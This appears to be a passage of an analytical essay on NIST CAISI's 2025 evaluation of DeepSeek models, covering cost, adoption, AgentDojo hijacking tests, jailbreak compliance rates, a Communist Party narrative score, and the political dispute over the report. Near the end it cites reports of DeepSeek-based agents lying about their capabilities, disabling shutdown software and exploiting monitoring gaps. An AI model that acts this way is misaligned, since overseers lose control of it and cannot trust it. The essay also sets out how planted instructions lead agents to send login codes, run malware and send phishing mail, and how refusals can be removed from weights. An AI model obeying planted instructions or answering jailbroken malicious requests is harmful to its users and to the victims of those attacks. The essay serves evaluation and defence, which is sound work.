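The cost result depends mostly on the choice of GPT-5-mini. OpenAI's list price for GPT-5 was $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so the coding task above would cost $2.25 with GPT-5, almost three times as much as with V3.1. NIST said in its summary that DeepSeek's models lag behind American ones in both performance and cost. The support for these two claims comes from different American models. GPT-5 and Opus 4 were clearly better than V3.1, and GPT-5-mini was cheaper. A reader could easily conclude that one American model was both better and cheaper.

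The method is defensible because a buyer wants to know whether any American model does the same job for less, and the fair way to find out is to look for the best-value match. CAISI also explained why it chose a smaller model and acknowledged that the match was imperfect, according to Daily Security Review. The method does not always favour the American side, and in 2026 CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than its American match on five of seven benchmarks. NIST's heading is harder to defend, because NIST wrote that DeepSeek models cost more than "comparable U.S. models" when the claim rested on only one pairing.

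The finding also went out of date almost immediately. On September 29, the day before CAISI published, DeepSeek released a new model, V3.2-Exp, and cut its prices. An article on CryptoRank, citing the testing firm Artificial Analysis, put the cut at more than 50% with no loss of performance. For every dollar that V3.1 cost on CAISI's tasks, GPT-5-mini cost about 65 cents. If the new model used as many tokens as V3.1, it would cost less than 50 cents, making GPT-5-mini at least 30% more expensive. CAISI could hardly have included a model released the day before, but a cost ranking that a single price change can reverse is weak evidence about the models themselves.

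CryptoRank also objected that CAISI had compared only the prices of online services, although users can run DeepSeek's models on their own machines, unlike GPT-5-mini. The objection is fair but limited, because a model as large as V3.1 needs a server with several of the most expensive processors, and running it in-house is cheaper only for an organisation that keeps the server busy. The price of GPT-5-mini is irrelevant to an organisation that must keep its data in-house, because it cannot run GPT-5-mini there.

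### Downloads and use

Price and performance have little direct bearing on safety, but they affect how many people use a model, and so how many a safety fault could reach. CAISI also measured use, and NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing sites had risen nearly 1,000%, or about elevenfold, since January 2025. The starting point was low because few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek before R1.

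CAISI's other measure was traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send queries to many models. Ticong reported that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries there in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model CAISI used as a baseline.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. A company may download a model once and serve it to a million customers, while an automated system may download the same files every night for one developer. People who use DeepSeek's app or pay a cloud host don't download anything. Many of the downloads may have been of the six smaller models that DeepSeek released with R1. CAISI did not test those models, so its scores don't measure their performance.

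Who is ahead can also depend on the measure. In its later report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST found that the model's first-month downloads from Hugging Face were 10% of R1's and less than 5% of gpt-oss's. So gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1, whose release had caused such alarm. On OpenRouter, however, V3.1 was ahead of the American baseline. Size probably accounts for some of the difference, since far more people can run gpt-oss themselves, while most users of V3.1 need a host.

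Adoption can also be measured by how many modified versions of a model people share. CryptoRank, drawing on CAISI's report, noted that people had shared more modified models based on Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face than on the models of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that there were over 100,000 by March 2026. These figures suggest that people are building on the weights, which a download count can't show, though many of the modified models probably have hardly any users. NIST's finding on adoption in the September report covered Chinese models in general, and Qwen accounted for a large part of the growth, but CAISI had tested only DeepSeek, so the report could not establish how secure or capable Qwen was.

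NIST credited R1's release with driving the adoption of Chinese models. The timing fits, and R1 certainly drew attention to them, but a rise in downloads after its release doesn't show how much was due to R1 and how much to Alibaba's steady stream of new models. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reported that by the end of 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 44.2% of downloads of popular new open models on Hugging Face and American developers for 27.9%.

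The unfavourable comparison with GPT-5 also did little to discourage users. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, has argued that for many applications the practical advantages of openness can outweigh small gains in raw performance. Chinese models' share of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter rose from less than 10% in the summer of 2025 to about 60% a year later, according to estimates in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter's customers shop around among models, so the share among American companies as a whole is probably much lower.

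## The September 2025 DeepSeek report: hijacking, jailbreaks and political content

CAISI used its other six benchmarks to test whether an attacker could turn a DeepSeek agent against its user, whether a jailbreak could get a model to help with crime, and how often a model's answers repeated Chinese Communist Party positions. NIST's announcement included one headline comparison for each test, and trade journalists published more of the rates from the full report.

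| Test | DeepSeek | American models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking, average over attacks | R1-0528: 12 times the American rate | not stated | NIST |
| Hijacking, sending out login codes | R1: 37% | 4% | Ticong |
| Hijacking, sending phishing emails | V3.1: 48% | 0% (leading model) | Daily Security Review |
| Malicious requests answered under jailbreak | R1-0528: 94% | 8% | NIST |
| Party narratives, English answers | V3.1: 5% | 2–3% | Ticong |
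| Party narratives, Chinese answers | V3.1: 12% | 2–3% | Ticong |

The American models did better in every row, but some rows are much more informative than others for someone who plans to run DeepSeek's weights.

### How the hijacking test works

An AI agent, such as an email assistant, receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. The model has no built-in way to distinguish its user's instructions from text in an email that looks like instructions. Attackers exploit this by planting instructions where the agent will read them.

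CAISI had described its method in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from January 2025, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. It used AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university. AgentDojo has four simulated settings (an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging service Slack and a bank), each with tools that the agent can use. A single trial goes as follows:

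1. The tester gives the agent a legitimate job, such as summarising the day's email.
2. Something the agent reads along the way contains the attacker's instructions, which ask for a different and harmful action.
3. The agent works until it finishes or gives up.
4. If it has completed the attacker's task, the trial counts as a hijacking.

CAISI added several malicious tasks of its own. In one, the agent downloads a program from an untrusted address and runs it on a simulated copy of the user's computer, which could give an attacker control of the machine. In another, it sends the user's cloud files to a stranger. In a third, it emails everyone the user is due to meet, with a personalised link to what look like meeting notes.

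CAISI used AgentDojo again for the DeepSeek evaluation, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025), which summarised the 69-page report. The attackers' goals were also similar. NIST said that hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login credentials, all in a simulation.

### How much easier DeepSeek's agents were to hijack

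Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were still, on average, 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. The ratio alone doesn't show how often either side failed, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%. But no agent can fail more than 100% of the time, so if NIST divided one average by the other, the American average was at most about 8%.

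The rates for single attacks are more informative. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model never did, according to Daily Security Review. The V3.1 figure probably mattered most to developers. V3.1 was the newest DeepSeek model that CAISI tested and the best of the three at software and hacking tasks, so for most of September 2025 developers building a DeepSeek agent would most likely have chosen it. NIST's ratio of 12 is for a different model, which was harder to hijack than V3.1.

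Low ability can't explain the high hijacking rates. DeepSeek's agents were weaker than the best American ones, and a weaker agent is more likely to fail at an attacker's task by accident. This would, if anything, have made DeepSeek's agents look safer.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because when one of two rates is close to zero, a few trials either way can change the ratio a great deal. If, for illustration, the 37% and the 4% each came from 100 trials, the true American rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, and R1 would be between 4 and 34 times as easy to hijack.

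The choice of attacks matters even more. In CAISI's January experiments, the strongest published attack worked 11% of the time on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. Testers from CAISI and UK AISI wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the workspace tasks and trying them on others. The best one worked 81% of the time, and it also worked in the other three settings. If an attack works 81% of the time on one model, it cannot work more than about 1.2 times as often on any other. A ratio of 12 therefore depends on attacks that mostly fail against American models, and the gap would look much smaller with attacks written for those models.

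Attackers can also try more than once. When CAISI repeated five attacks on Claude 25 times each, their average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If tries were independent, an attack that works 4% of the time would succeed at least once in 25 tries about 64% of the time, and one that works 37% of the time would almost certainly succeed. Real tries are not fully independent, because some attacks almost always fail on a given model. Still, DeepSeek's disadvantage is much greater against an attacker with one chance than against one who can keep trying.

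A later public contest supports the view that the difference was real, though every model was hijacked at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. Failure rates differed sharply, and more capable models did not consistently fail less often. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. Stronger attacks in September would therefore probably have raised both DeepSeek's and the American models' rates and left the order the same.

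Of CAISI's three safety subjects, hijacking is the one where its tests most clearly substituted for testing that DeepSeek had not published. DeepSeek's safety report in *Nature* contains nothing on how R1 behaves as an agent. A company choosing a model for an email assistant could use CAISI's result directly. Open weights do little to undermine that result, because users have no reason to remove a protection that benefits them. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI also advised companies to add guards that monitor agents as they run. Even the American models' 4% hijacking rate would be far too high for an unattended agent that reads mail from strangers.

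### The jailbreak test

For the jailbreak test, CAISI gave each model "overtly malicious" requests, using a common and publicly known jailbreaking technique. Ticong described the requests as covering phishing, malware and other uses that developers normally forbid. Making the malicious purpose explicit keeps scoring simple, because a model that refuses can't be rejecting a legitimate request. But it also leaves out harder cases. People who want help breaking into a system rarely say so, and much of the work looks identical to what a legitimate security tester does.

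NIST reported that R1-0528 "responded to" 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Ticong gave ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models, and described the DeepSeek answers as detailed. NIST's 94% is just outside Ticong's DeepSeek range, but the discrepancy is trivial next to the gap between the DeepSeek and American models. Sampling error is also unimportant here. Even if CAISI had used only 30 requests, a model that answered 28 of them would probably have a true rate of at least 78% or so.

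Cisco and DeepSeek had already found that jailbreaks usually worked on R1. CAISI's main addition was to extend the finding to newer models. NIST called R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model in this test as well, so V3.1 presumably complied with at least 94% of the jailbroken requests. That is surprising, because V3, from which DeepSeek developed V3.1, had resisted jailbreaks far better than R1 in DeepSeek's own test. CAISI's technique may have been stronger, or DeepSeek may have weakened V3's resistance when it added a reasoning mode to V3.1.

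The 94% is best read as a measure of R1-0528's compliance with malicious requests, because a model can comply and still produce a program that doesn't run. The performance tests, where DeepSeek's models were well behind in hacking, are a better guide to how useful its help was. CAISI handled this distinction more carefully in 2026, when it scored the level of relevant detail separately from compliance.

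Developers' filters may also have blocked some unsafe answers from GPT-5 and Opus 4, while DeepSeek's weights were tested without a filter. DeepSeek has one as well, and in the company's own test it cut R1's unsafe answers under jailbreak to 4.3%, lower than the 8% CAISI measured for the American models. These results show that a filter alone could account for a large part of the difference between two products, but not that DeepSeek's website was safer than ChatGPT, because the two tests used different questions and attacks.

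OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of NIST's reference models, helps to separate the two explanations because it is also open-weight and comes with no filter. If the top of Ticong's range is the worst score of any American model, gpt-oss answered no more than 12% of the requests, relying only on its trained refusals. DeepSeek could therefore have trained R1-0528 to resist a well-known technique far better than it did. Laboratories that rerun old jailbreaks against each new model, as OpenAI does, would normally catch a 94% failure rate before release.

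### Refusals in weights that anyone can change

Refusal scores can understate how easily an open-weight model can be misused, because someone running it on their own machine can remove its refusals altogether. CAISI did not say this in its September announcement, but in a later assessment of another Chinese open-weight model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it called results of this kind a "lower bound" because they measure only how easily people can misuse a model through prompting.

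A criminal with modest technical skill would therefore get little extra help from R1-0528's 94% compliance rate. If the model had refused every request in CAISI's test, that person could have abliterated it or downloaded a copy that someone else had altered. They could do the same with gpt-oss, despite its good score.

The score matters more to people who use the weights as DeepSeek released them. If a shop builds a customer-service chatbot on V3.1, its customers can't alter the weights, but they can type whatever they like. The shop needs to know how readily the model will write a phishing email, or something worse, under its name. A casual troublemaker who uses a cloud host's copy of the model is also limited to typing prompts. CAISI's figures are useful in these cases, and they suggest that anyone hosting a DeepSeek model should add a filter.

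Hosts can also improve the weights. Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats and resists jailbreaks better, according to Ticong. Developers usually make such fixes after their own testing, but Huawei had no part in training R1. Open weights make these repairs possible, but a repaired copy protects only the people who choose it, and the original is still available to download.

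### Testing for Communist Party narratives

CAISI wrote its own political test because, as Tom's Hardware noted, no standard one existed. It asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, and checked the answers against a list of narratives associated with the Party. NIST described these narratives as "inaccurate and misleading", which implies that a model could agree with the Party on an accurate point without penalty.

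NIST later gave the measure a name, the CCP alignment score, and defined it as the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model aligns with when asked a question from the set. If question *i* has *kᵢ* talking points on its list and the model's answer aligns with *aᵢ* of them, the score over *N* questions is

score = (100 / *N*) × Σ (*aᵢ* / *kᵢ*).

A model could score 12% by repeating every listed point in about one answer in eight and none in the rest, or by repeating about one listed point in eight in every answer. A reader would easily notice the first pattern but not the second.

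V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for the American models, according to Ticong. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of these narratives as the American ones. That fits V3.1's results in Chinese but is about double its ratio in English. The American scores are probably a fair estimate of the background level, since a model can repeat a misleading claim from its training data without anyone having deliberately trained it to.

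With only 190 questions, the small English gap is uncertain. As a rough check, if CAISI had scored each answer simply as aligned or not, V3.1 would have had nine or ten aligned answers in English and an American model four to six, a difference that chance alone could produce. In Chinese, V3.1 would have had about 23, which chance could not plausibly explain. CAISI's scoring by fractions of a list reduces the noise somewhat, so the English difference may well be real, but people who use V3.1 in English are unlikely to see propaganda often.

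These answers are harder to judge than those in the jailbreak test. NIST did not name the judge in its announcements, but CAISI used AI models to grade refusals in 2026, so a model may have graded these answers too. The judge had to decide whether an answer that reports the Party's view alongside others "aligns" with it, and counting such answers as aligned would produce higher scores. Because the same judge presumably graded every model, the comparison between models is more reliable than any single score, as with CAISI's coding results.

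A more serious weakness is that CAISI's score doesn't capture refusals or omissions. A model that declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre repeats no talking points, so under NIST's definition it should score zero, the same as a model that gives a full and accurate answer. Refusal is a large part of what other researchers mean by censorship. A study reported in *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) found that Chinese models were more likely than others to refuse political questions and to answer them inaccurately. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, described tests in which the Chinese models' answers, when they gave any, were much shorter and sometimes left out key information or invented facts.

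The test also covered only Chinese government influence, because the Action Plan focused on Chinese Communist Party talking points. That focus was reasonable given what Chinese law requires of chatbots. A low score means only that a model doesn't repeat the listed Chinese narratives. CAISI didn't examine whether American models lean towards Washington's view of the same events, so the results can't show that those models are politically neutral.

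### Censorship in the weights and in the app

DeepSeek can control what users read about politics through a filter on its website and app and through the model's training. Ticong pointed out that because CAISI ran the weights without the filter, any Chinese Communist Party narratives in the answers had to come from the model.

R1dacted, a study CEIAS cited, had also run R1 locally and found censorship in the model itself. The evidence on R1-0528 is particularly consistent. China Media Project (2025), a research group that follows Chinese media, wrote in June that this was the most strictly controlled version DeepSeek had released, citing data from SpeechMap.ai, a nonprofit that tests what chatbots will say. On sensitive questions, especially about China, R1-0528 kept giving template answers that resembled official statements. NIST said in December that R1-0528 was the most censored Chinese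 model CAISI had tested. In Chinese, the model aligned with about 26% of the talking points, on a larger set of questions and narratives than the September one.

R1-0528 had the tightest political controls of any DeepSeek model, and it also answered 94% of malicious requests under a well-known jailbreak. It is hard to know how DeepSeek divided its effort, but this combination is what one would expect if the company trained the model carefully on subjects its regulator punishes and much less on refusing to help with hacking and fraud.

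Filtering in the app may explain why some testers found little difference between languages. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, testers put over 100 prompts on about 30 topics to three Chinese chatbots, which treated questions in English, French and Japanese almost the same as questions in Mandarin. The testers counted refusals as well as official-sounding answers, and DeepSeek refused most often. DeepSeek's app may filter answers in addition to any censorship trained into the model, whereas CAISI tested only the trained model and scored only narratives, not refusals. CAISI's figures therefore probably understate how much censorship users of the app encounter.

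For someone who downloads the weights, the bias that matters is the one trained into the model. Every copy has it, including those on American cloud services, and a privacy rule or a ban on the app does not remove it. But Perplexity had shown in February that retraining could get R1 to answer questions it used to evade, and a host with enough skill could presumably do the same for V3.1.

### What CAISI did not test

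According to Daily Security Review, CAISI described its findings as preliminary and limited to the areas it had tested, and called for later work to cover more areas and include longer-term safety assessments. American laboratories treat some of the untested areas as essential.

The published findings don't cover biological or chemical weapons. The closest test was GPQA, which includes biology and chemistry questions, but a model can do well on those without being able to help anyone make a weapon. In February 2025, Amodei claimed that R1 was unusually bad at withholding information about biological weapons. The claim was specific and alarming, and CAISI was well placed to check it because it had access to the weights and to federal experts. CAISI asked the Chinese model GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions in a July 2026 assessment, but scored the answers only for compliance and detail, not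 for accuracy.

CAISI also reported nothing about whether DeepSeek's models mislead users, ignore limits or resist being switched off without being prompted to, which laboratories also look for. Its hijacking test covers only agents that go wrong because an outsider plants an instruction. Later reports suggest that testing for unprompted misbehaviour would have been worthwhile. AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) describes a 2026 case in which agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their capabilities. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a Chinese AI-safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. These findings concern later models,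 so they don't show how V3.1 would have behaved in such tests.

CAISI tested coding and political answers separately, which left another gap. Ordinary bug fixes won't reveal a coding fault that appears only when a prompt mentions politics, and neither will political questions that ask for no code. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's models tended to write flawed code when a prompt mentioned subjects Beijing considers sensitive, particularly repressed minorities, according to FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China. Despite the brief's title, CrowdStrike's finding does not establish intent. Political training could easily have unplanned side effects, and the only practical way to find them is to combine the subjects in one test. CEIAS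 gave a milder example of the same spillover, a study that found party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism.

Finally, NIST reported results only for the models as DeepSeek had released them. The September tests therefore could not show how much hacking ability a copy keeps once someone has removed its refusals, or whether such a copy is also easier to hijack. The hijacking risk affects ordinary users, since people share many modified models online and those who download one may not know what else the modification changed. CAISI took the same approach ten months later when it assessed GLM-5.2, testing every model with its trained safeguards in place and no altered versions.

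## October to December 2025: how the DeepSeek report was presented and disputed

CAISI's findings on DeepSeek appeared in a 69-page technical report and a short NIST announcement, which included a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick near the top. The announcement and Lutnick's statement were worded much more confidently than the report, and most people who heard about the evaluation that autumn probably saw them, or news stories based on them, instead.

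### From "may pose a risk" to "dangerous"

In the technical report, CAISI called its results preliminary and warned that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. CAISI added that it did not mean to claim that any model was better than another, on a particular task or in general. Some of this is routine, since NIST includes similar disclaimers in many publications that name commercial products. Still, these caveats are hard to reconcile with the announcement, which NIST opened by stating that DeepSeek's models lag behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

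Lutnick also described the danger more strongly than CAISI did. CAISI wrote that the expanding use of DeepSeek's models "may pose a risk" to application developers, consumers and national security, and NIST kept the word "may". Lutnick said that the report shows why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His statement covered all foreign AI, which would include France's Mistral, although the report's subject was three models by one Chinese company. CAISI's own advice was milder. According to Daily Security Review's summary, it advised buyers to prefer models that resist manipulation and to count the cost of any safeguards they have to add.

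On performance, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That is a fair description of the hacking tests, but not of the mathematics tests, where V3.1 beat Anthropic's Opus 4, or of MMLU-Pro, where V3.1 was about a point behind the best American model.

In a social media post that Tom's Hardware reproduced, Lutnick added that letting adversaries control AI "poses serious risks to our security". That concern applies much more to DeepSeek's app than to the weights CAISI tested, because a company that downloads V3.1 and runs it on its own servers controls that copy.

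Lutnick called the evaluation one of "American vs. adversary AI", and readers soon thought the phrase came from the testers. *The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk*, an article that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted, attributed the label to the report, as did the report's best-known critic. The mistake is understandable, because NIST also used the word "adversary" when it listed CAISI's duties. NIST updated the announcement on November 20 but left Lutnick's statement in place.

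### Ratios and percentage points

NIST reported three of its key findings as comparisons, without the underlying figures. It found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models, that agents built on them were 12 times as likely to follow a hijacker's instructions, and that one American model cost 35% less. NIST gave rates for both DeepSeek and American models only in its finding on jailbreaks.

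A ratio can look large when the rates behind it are small. If the American rate is *q* percent and DeepSeek's rate is *d* percentage points higher, then

ratio = (*q* + *d*) / *q* = 1 + *d*/*q*.

A gap of nine percentage points is a ratio of 4 when the American rate is 3%, but only 1.3 when it is 30%. Ticong, Daily Security Review and NIST published the rates needed to do the same calculation for CAISI's results.

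| Comparison | DeepSeek | American models | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party narratives in Chinese (V3.1) | 12% | 2–3% | 4 to 6 | 9 to 10 |
| Party narratives in English (V3.1) | 5% | 2–3% | 1.7 to 2.5 | 2 to 3 |
| Hijacked into sending login codes (R1) | 37% | 4% | 9 | 33 |
| Hijacked into sending phishing emails (V3.1) | 48% | 0% | undefined | 48 |
| Malicious requests answered under jailbreak (R1-0528) | 94% | 8% | 12 | 86 |

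Of the report's findings, the political one shrinks most when the full figures are given. In Chinese, V3.1 avoided 88% of the listed talking points, and the American models avoided 97% or 98%. It is correct to say either that V3.1 repeated four times as many talking points or that the American models avoided about 10% more, but the first description is more likely to make a headline.

The hijacking figure is harder to judge because NIST published no averages with it, though the rates for single attacks suggest that the gap was large. If an email agent received 200 planted instructions a year like those in the login-code test, R1 would follow about 74 of them and an American model about eight. The ratio is useful to someone choosing between the two, but the American model's eight failures matter more to a company deciding whether to let any agent read its mail.

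MeriTalk misreported the cost comparison, saying that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more than a comparable American one. If the American model costs 65 cents for every dollar spent on V3.1, then V3.1 costs about 54% more (1/0.65 ≈ 1.54), so the error made DeepSeek look better than CAISI's figures did. MeriTalk also reported that DeepSeek was 20% behind in solving tasks, but NIST's "over 20%" applied only to software and hacking tasks and used DeepSeek's score as the baseline.

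An average of percentage savings can also differ from what a buyer would save overall. Suppose the American model is 50% cheaper on a benchmark of two-cent questions and 20% cheaper on a benchmark of one-dollar coding tasks. The average saving is 35%, but someone who buys one of each saves 21 cents out of $1.02, or about 21%. NIST's announcement doesn't make clear how CAISI weighted its 13 benchmarks and gives no dollar costs.

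### Two readings in Washington

Members of Congress who wanted to restrict DeepSeek quickly used the report to support their case. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, told Axios he hoped the report would win more bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies said it confirmed long-standing warnings and compared the spread of Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids". Washington has spent years trying to keep equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, out of networks.

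CAISI's evidence was only loosely connected to LaHood's bill. Lawmakers had proposed the bill in February 2025, during the alarm over DeepSeek's app. The strongest argument for it is that the app sends what officials type to China, and none of CAISI's key findings concerns that. The hijacking results matter when an agency contractor builds an agent on downloaded weights, and a ban on the app would not prevent that.

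Jack Burnham, an analyst at FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, also accepted the measurements but drew almost the opposite lesson from Lutnick's. In *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), he stressed that DeepSeek had nearly caught up in science and mathematics and that its newer models far outperformed its older ones. He judged American controls on exports of advanced chips insufficient because DeepSeek had made this progress despite them. He called for wider restrictions, screening of American investment in Chinese technology, and an end to the hiring freeze that limited enforcement at the Commerce Department.

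CAISI's scores support both the claim Lutnick's argument needed, that DeepSeek was far behind, and the one Burnham's needed, that it was catching up, because Lutnick was describing the gap at one date and Burnham was describing a trend. But Burnham's conclusion does not follow from the scores alone. CAISI did not measure which chips DeepSeek used, and rapid progress under the controls could equally be an argument that they don't work.

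None of Burnham's recommendations would make a DeepSeek model safer to use. He also conflated the two security tests, writing that testers had easily got the models to comply with malicious "user queries" such as stealing passwords and running malware. Those examples came from the hijacking tests, in which the user was the victim and a third party supplied the malicious instructions. The difference matters much more to a company deciding what protection to buy than to someone arguing about chip exports.

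### Hartford's critique and the replies to it

The sharpest early criticism came from Eric Hartford, whose essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes Dolphin, a family of open models without the usual refusals, and says so at the end of the essay. His work depends on companies continuing to release weights, so he, like Lutnick, has an interest in the dispute.

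Much of his essay is about what people believed the report had found. He described online claims that DeepSeek's weights were spying on users, and pointed out that CAISI had presented no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft. He distinguished DeepSeek's own service, which sends prompts to China, from copies run on the user's machine or another company's servers. He is right that this distinction is essential, and NIST's announcement did not make it. But he accused NIST of blurring these cases on purpose, when CAISI's testers had kept them separate by running the weights themselves.

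Hartford went further and wrote that readers would find no malicious code because there isn't any. The fact that CAISI didn't mention any can't establish that, since a hidden trigger could escape any test now available. He also invited readers to run the model at home and watch their network traffic, saying they would see no data leaving. This is a good test of whether the files contact China by themselves, but it does not cover an agent that has permission to send email. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent out login codes with the tools their users had given them, and an agent running in the user's own office could do the same.

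Hartford complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Llama, Mistral and Falcon, and argued that doing so would have shown the faults to be common to open models. He mentioned gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, only to call it "hilariously easy to jailbreak", and gave no figures. CAISI had in fact included gpt-oss in its comparison. It found that the model answered no more than about 12% of the jailbroken requests and resisted hijacking at least as well as any DeepSeek model. An open-weight model therefore need not fail as often as DeepSeek's did.

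Hartford's complaint is stronger if narrowed to the point that one model from one American company can't show how American open models do in general. In Cisco's test in early 2025, the same attack that always worked on R1 worked 96% of the time on the largest Llama 3.1 model. Had CAISI included a Llama model, it might have had to report that DeepSeek's models resembled Meta's and that OpenAI's was the exception. Hartford also wanted a comparison with GPT-3 from 2020, which is less useful because nobody choosing a model in October 2025 was considering GPT-3.

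The closed reference models were also a narrow choice. All of them came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had signed testing agreements with the institute in 2024. MeriTalk noted the absence of xAI's Grok, which has produced misinformation and hateful language. Google's models were also missing, and including them might have changed the hijacking ratio. In the large public hijacking contest that CAISI later described, attacks worked 0.5% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That ratio of 17 between two American models is larger than the ratio of 12 that NIST announced between DeepSeek and U.S. frontier models. The contest used different attacks, so the two ratios aren't directly comparable, but U.S. frontier models clearly differ in security.

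CAISI later partly conceded the point about open weights. In its 2026 assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, NIST wrote that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are. This applies equally to gpt-oss and DeepSeek. The same assessment found that GLM-5.2 may be more robust than the other Chinese models CAISI had tested, so robustness probably depends more on the developer than on the country.

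**Political answers and Chinese data.** Hartford thought it unsurprising that a model trained on Chinese data under Chinese censorship law reflects Chinese perspectives, and he denied that this was a security vulnerability. He has a good case on the second point. A slanted answer about Taiwan can mislead a reader, but it doesn't give an attacker access to a computer. NIST's announcement nevertheless listed censorship and security flaws in the same sentence as risks to national security.

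The training data is a less convincing explanation. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) compared R1-0528 with earlier versions of R1. The earlier versions sometimes gave stock political answers too, but where possible they tried to match the depth of chatbots such as ChatGPT. R1-0528 fell back on slogans about Xi Jinping's leadership and a "community of shared destiny for mankind". It came out only four months after the original R1, and the body of Chinese writing can't have changed much in that time. DeepSeek probably trained the newer model more firmly on these subjects. The only good answer to Hartford's other complaint, that CAISI never tested American models for American bias, is that the White House hadn't asked for it.

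Hartford called the use of private benchmarks "advocacy research" because nobody else can reproduce the results. Private benchmarks are usually defended as a way to stop developers from training on the answers. They do help with that, but Hartford was worried about the testers, and keeping the questions private doesn't stop an agency from choosing ones that suit its case.

Hartford's objection is stronger against some findings than others. The jailbreak technique and AgentDojo were both public, and Cisco and DeepSeek had each already found that most jailbreaks worked on R1. The objection is stronger against the political test, which CAISI wrote itself, although separate evidence on R1-0528 points to the same conclusion as the test. An agency can reduce the problem without publishing its questions by committing to its benchmarks before it sees any scores, as NIST reported doing for DeepSeek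 V4 Pro in 2026. It could also let an outside body rerun the private tests in confidence.

Hartford's broadest charge was that the report was a policy document meant to protect American companies. He predicted that Americans would call it protectionism if China published a report calling Meta's Llama dangerous because people could jailbreak it, and he is probably right. Lutnick's statement also makes a commercial purpose difficult to deny, since he promised "continued U.S. leadership in AI" while describing the danger.

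But a commercial purpose doesn't make the measurements wrong, and some evidence suggests that CAISI's staff measured fairly. CAISI disclosed that OpenAI's models had sometimes looked up answers to hacking challenges online, and NIST listed no such case for the DeepSeek and Alibaba models. CAISI also reported in 2026 that V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable American model on most benchmarks. On the public record, the slant is in which models CAISI compared, which subjects it tested and which numbers NIST put in the headings.

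Hartford was wrong to write in his essay that DeepSeek had released everything needed to recreate its models from scratch, because the company has not released its training data. He also described the cost finding as a claim about the price per token, when CAISI had compared the cost of completing tasks. Neither mistake affects his best arguments, which concern the single open American model and how officials described the results.

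### DeepSeek's silence and the question of a fix

Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government appears to have replied to the report publicly. DeepSeek may have seen little to gain from replying. Two weeks before the report, it had published its own finding that jailbreaks usually worked on R1 without a filter, so it could hardly have disputed CAISI's similar result for a later version.

Beijing has answered other American accusations. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying abilities from American models on an industrial scale by training on their outputs. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reported that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress to its own technological strength. Such a reply is general and gives outsiders no figures to check.

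Much of the value of a developer's own safety testing comes from the company fixing what the tests find, and no one has shown that CAISI's report led to a fix. CAISI had no agreement with DeepSeek and no power to require a retest. The later evidence is mixed. In 2026, FAR.AI's testers found that a jailbreak shared on social media for the older DeepSeek V3.2 still worked unchanged on V4 Pro, according to *Security Stress Test*. A Chinese safety group found in October 2026 that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than its predecessors, but this was more than a year after CAISI's report, and DeepSeek had other reasons to improve, including pressure from its own regulators and customers.

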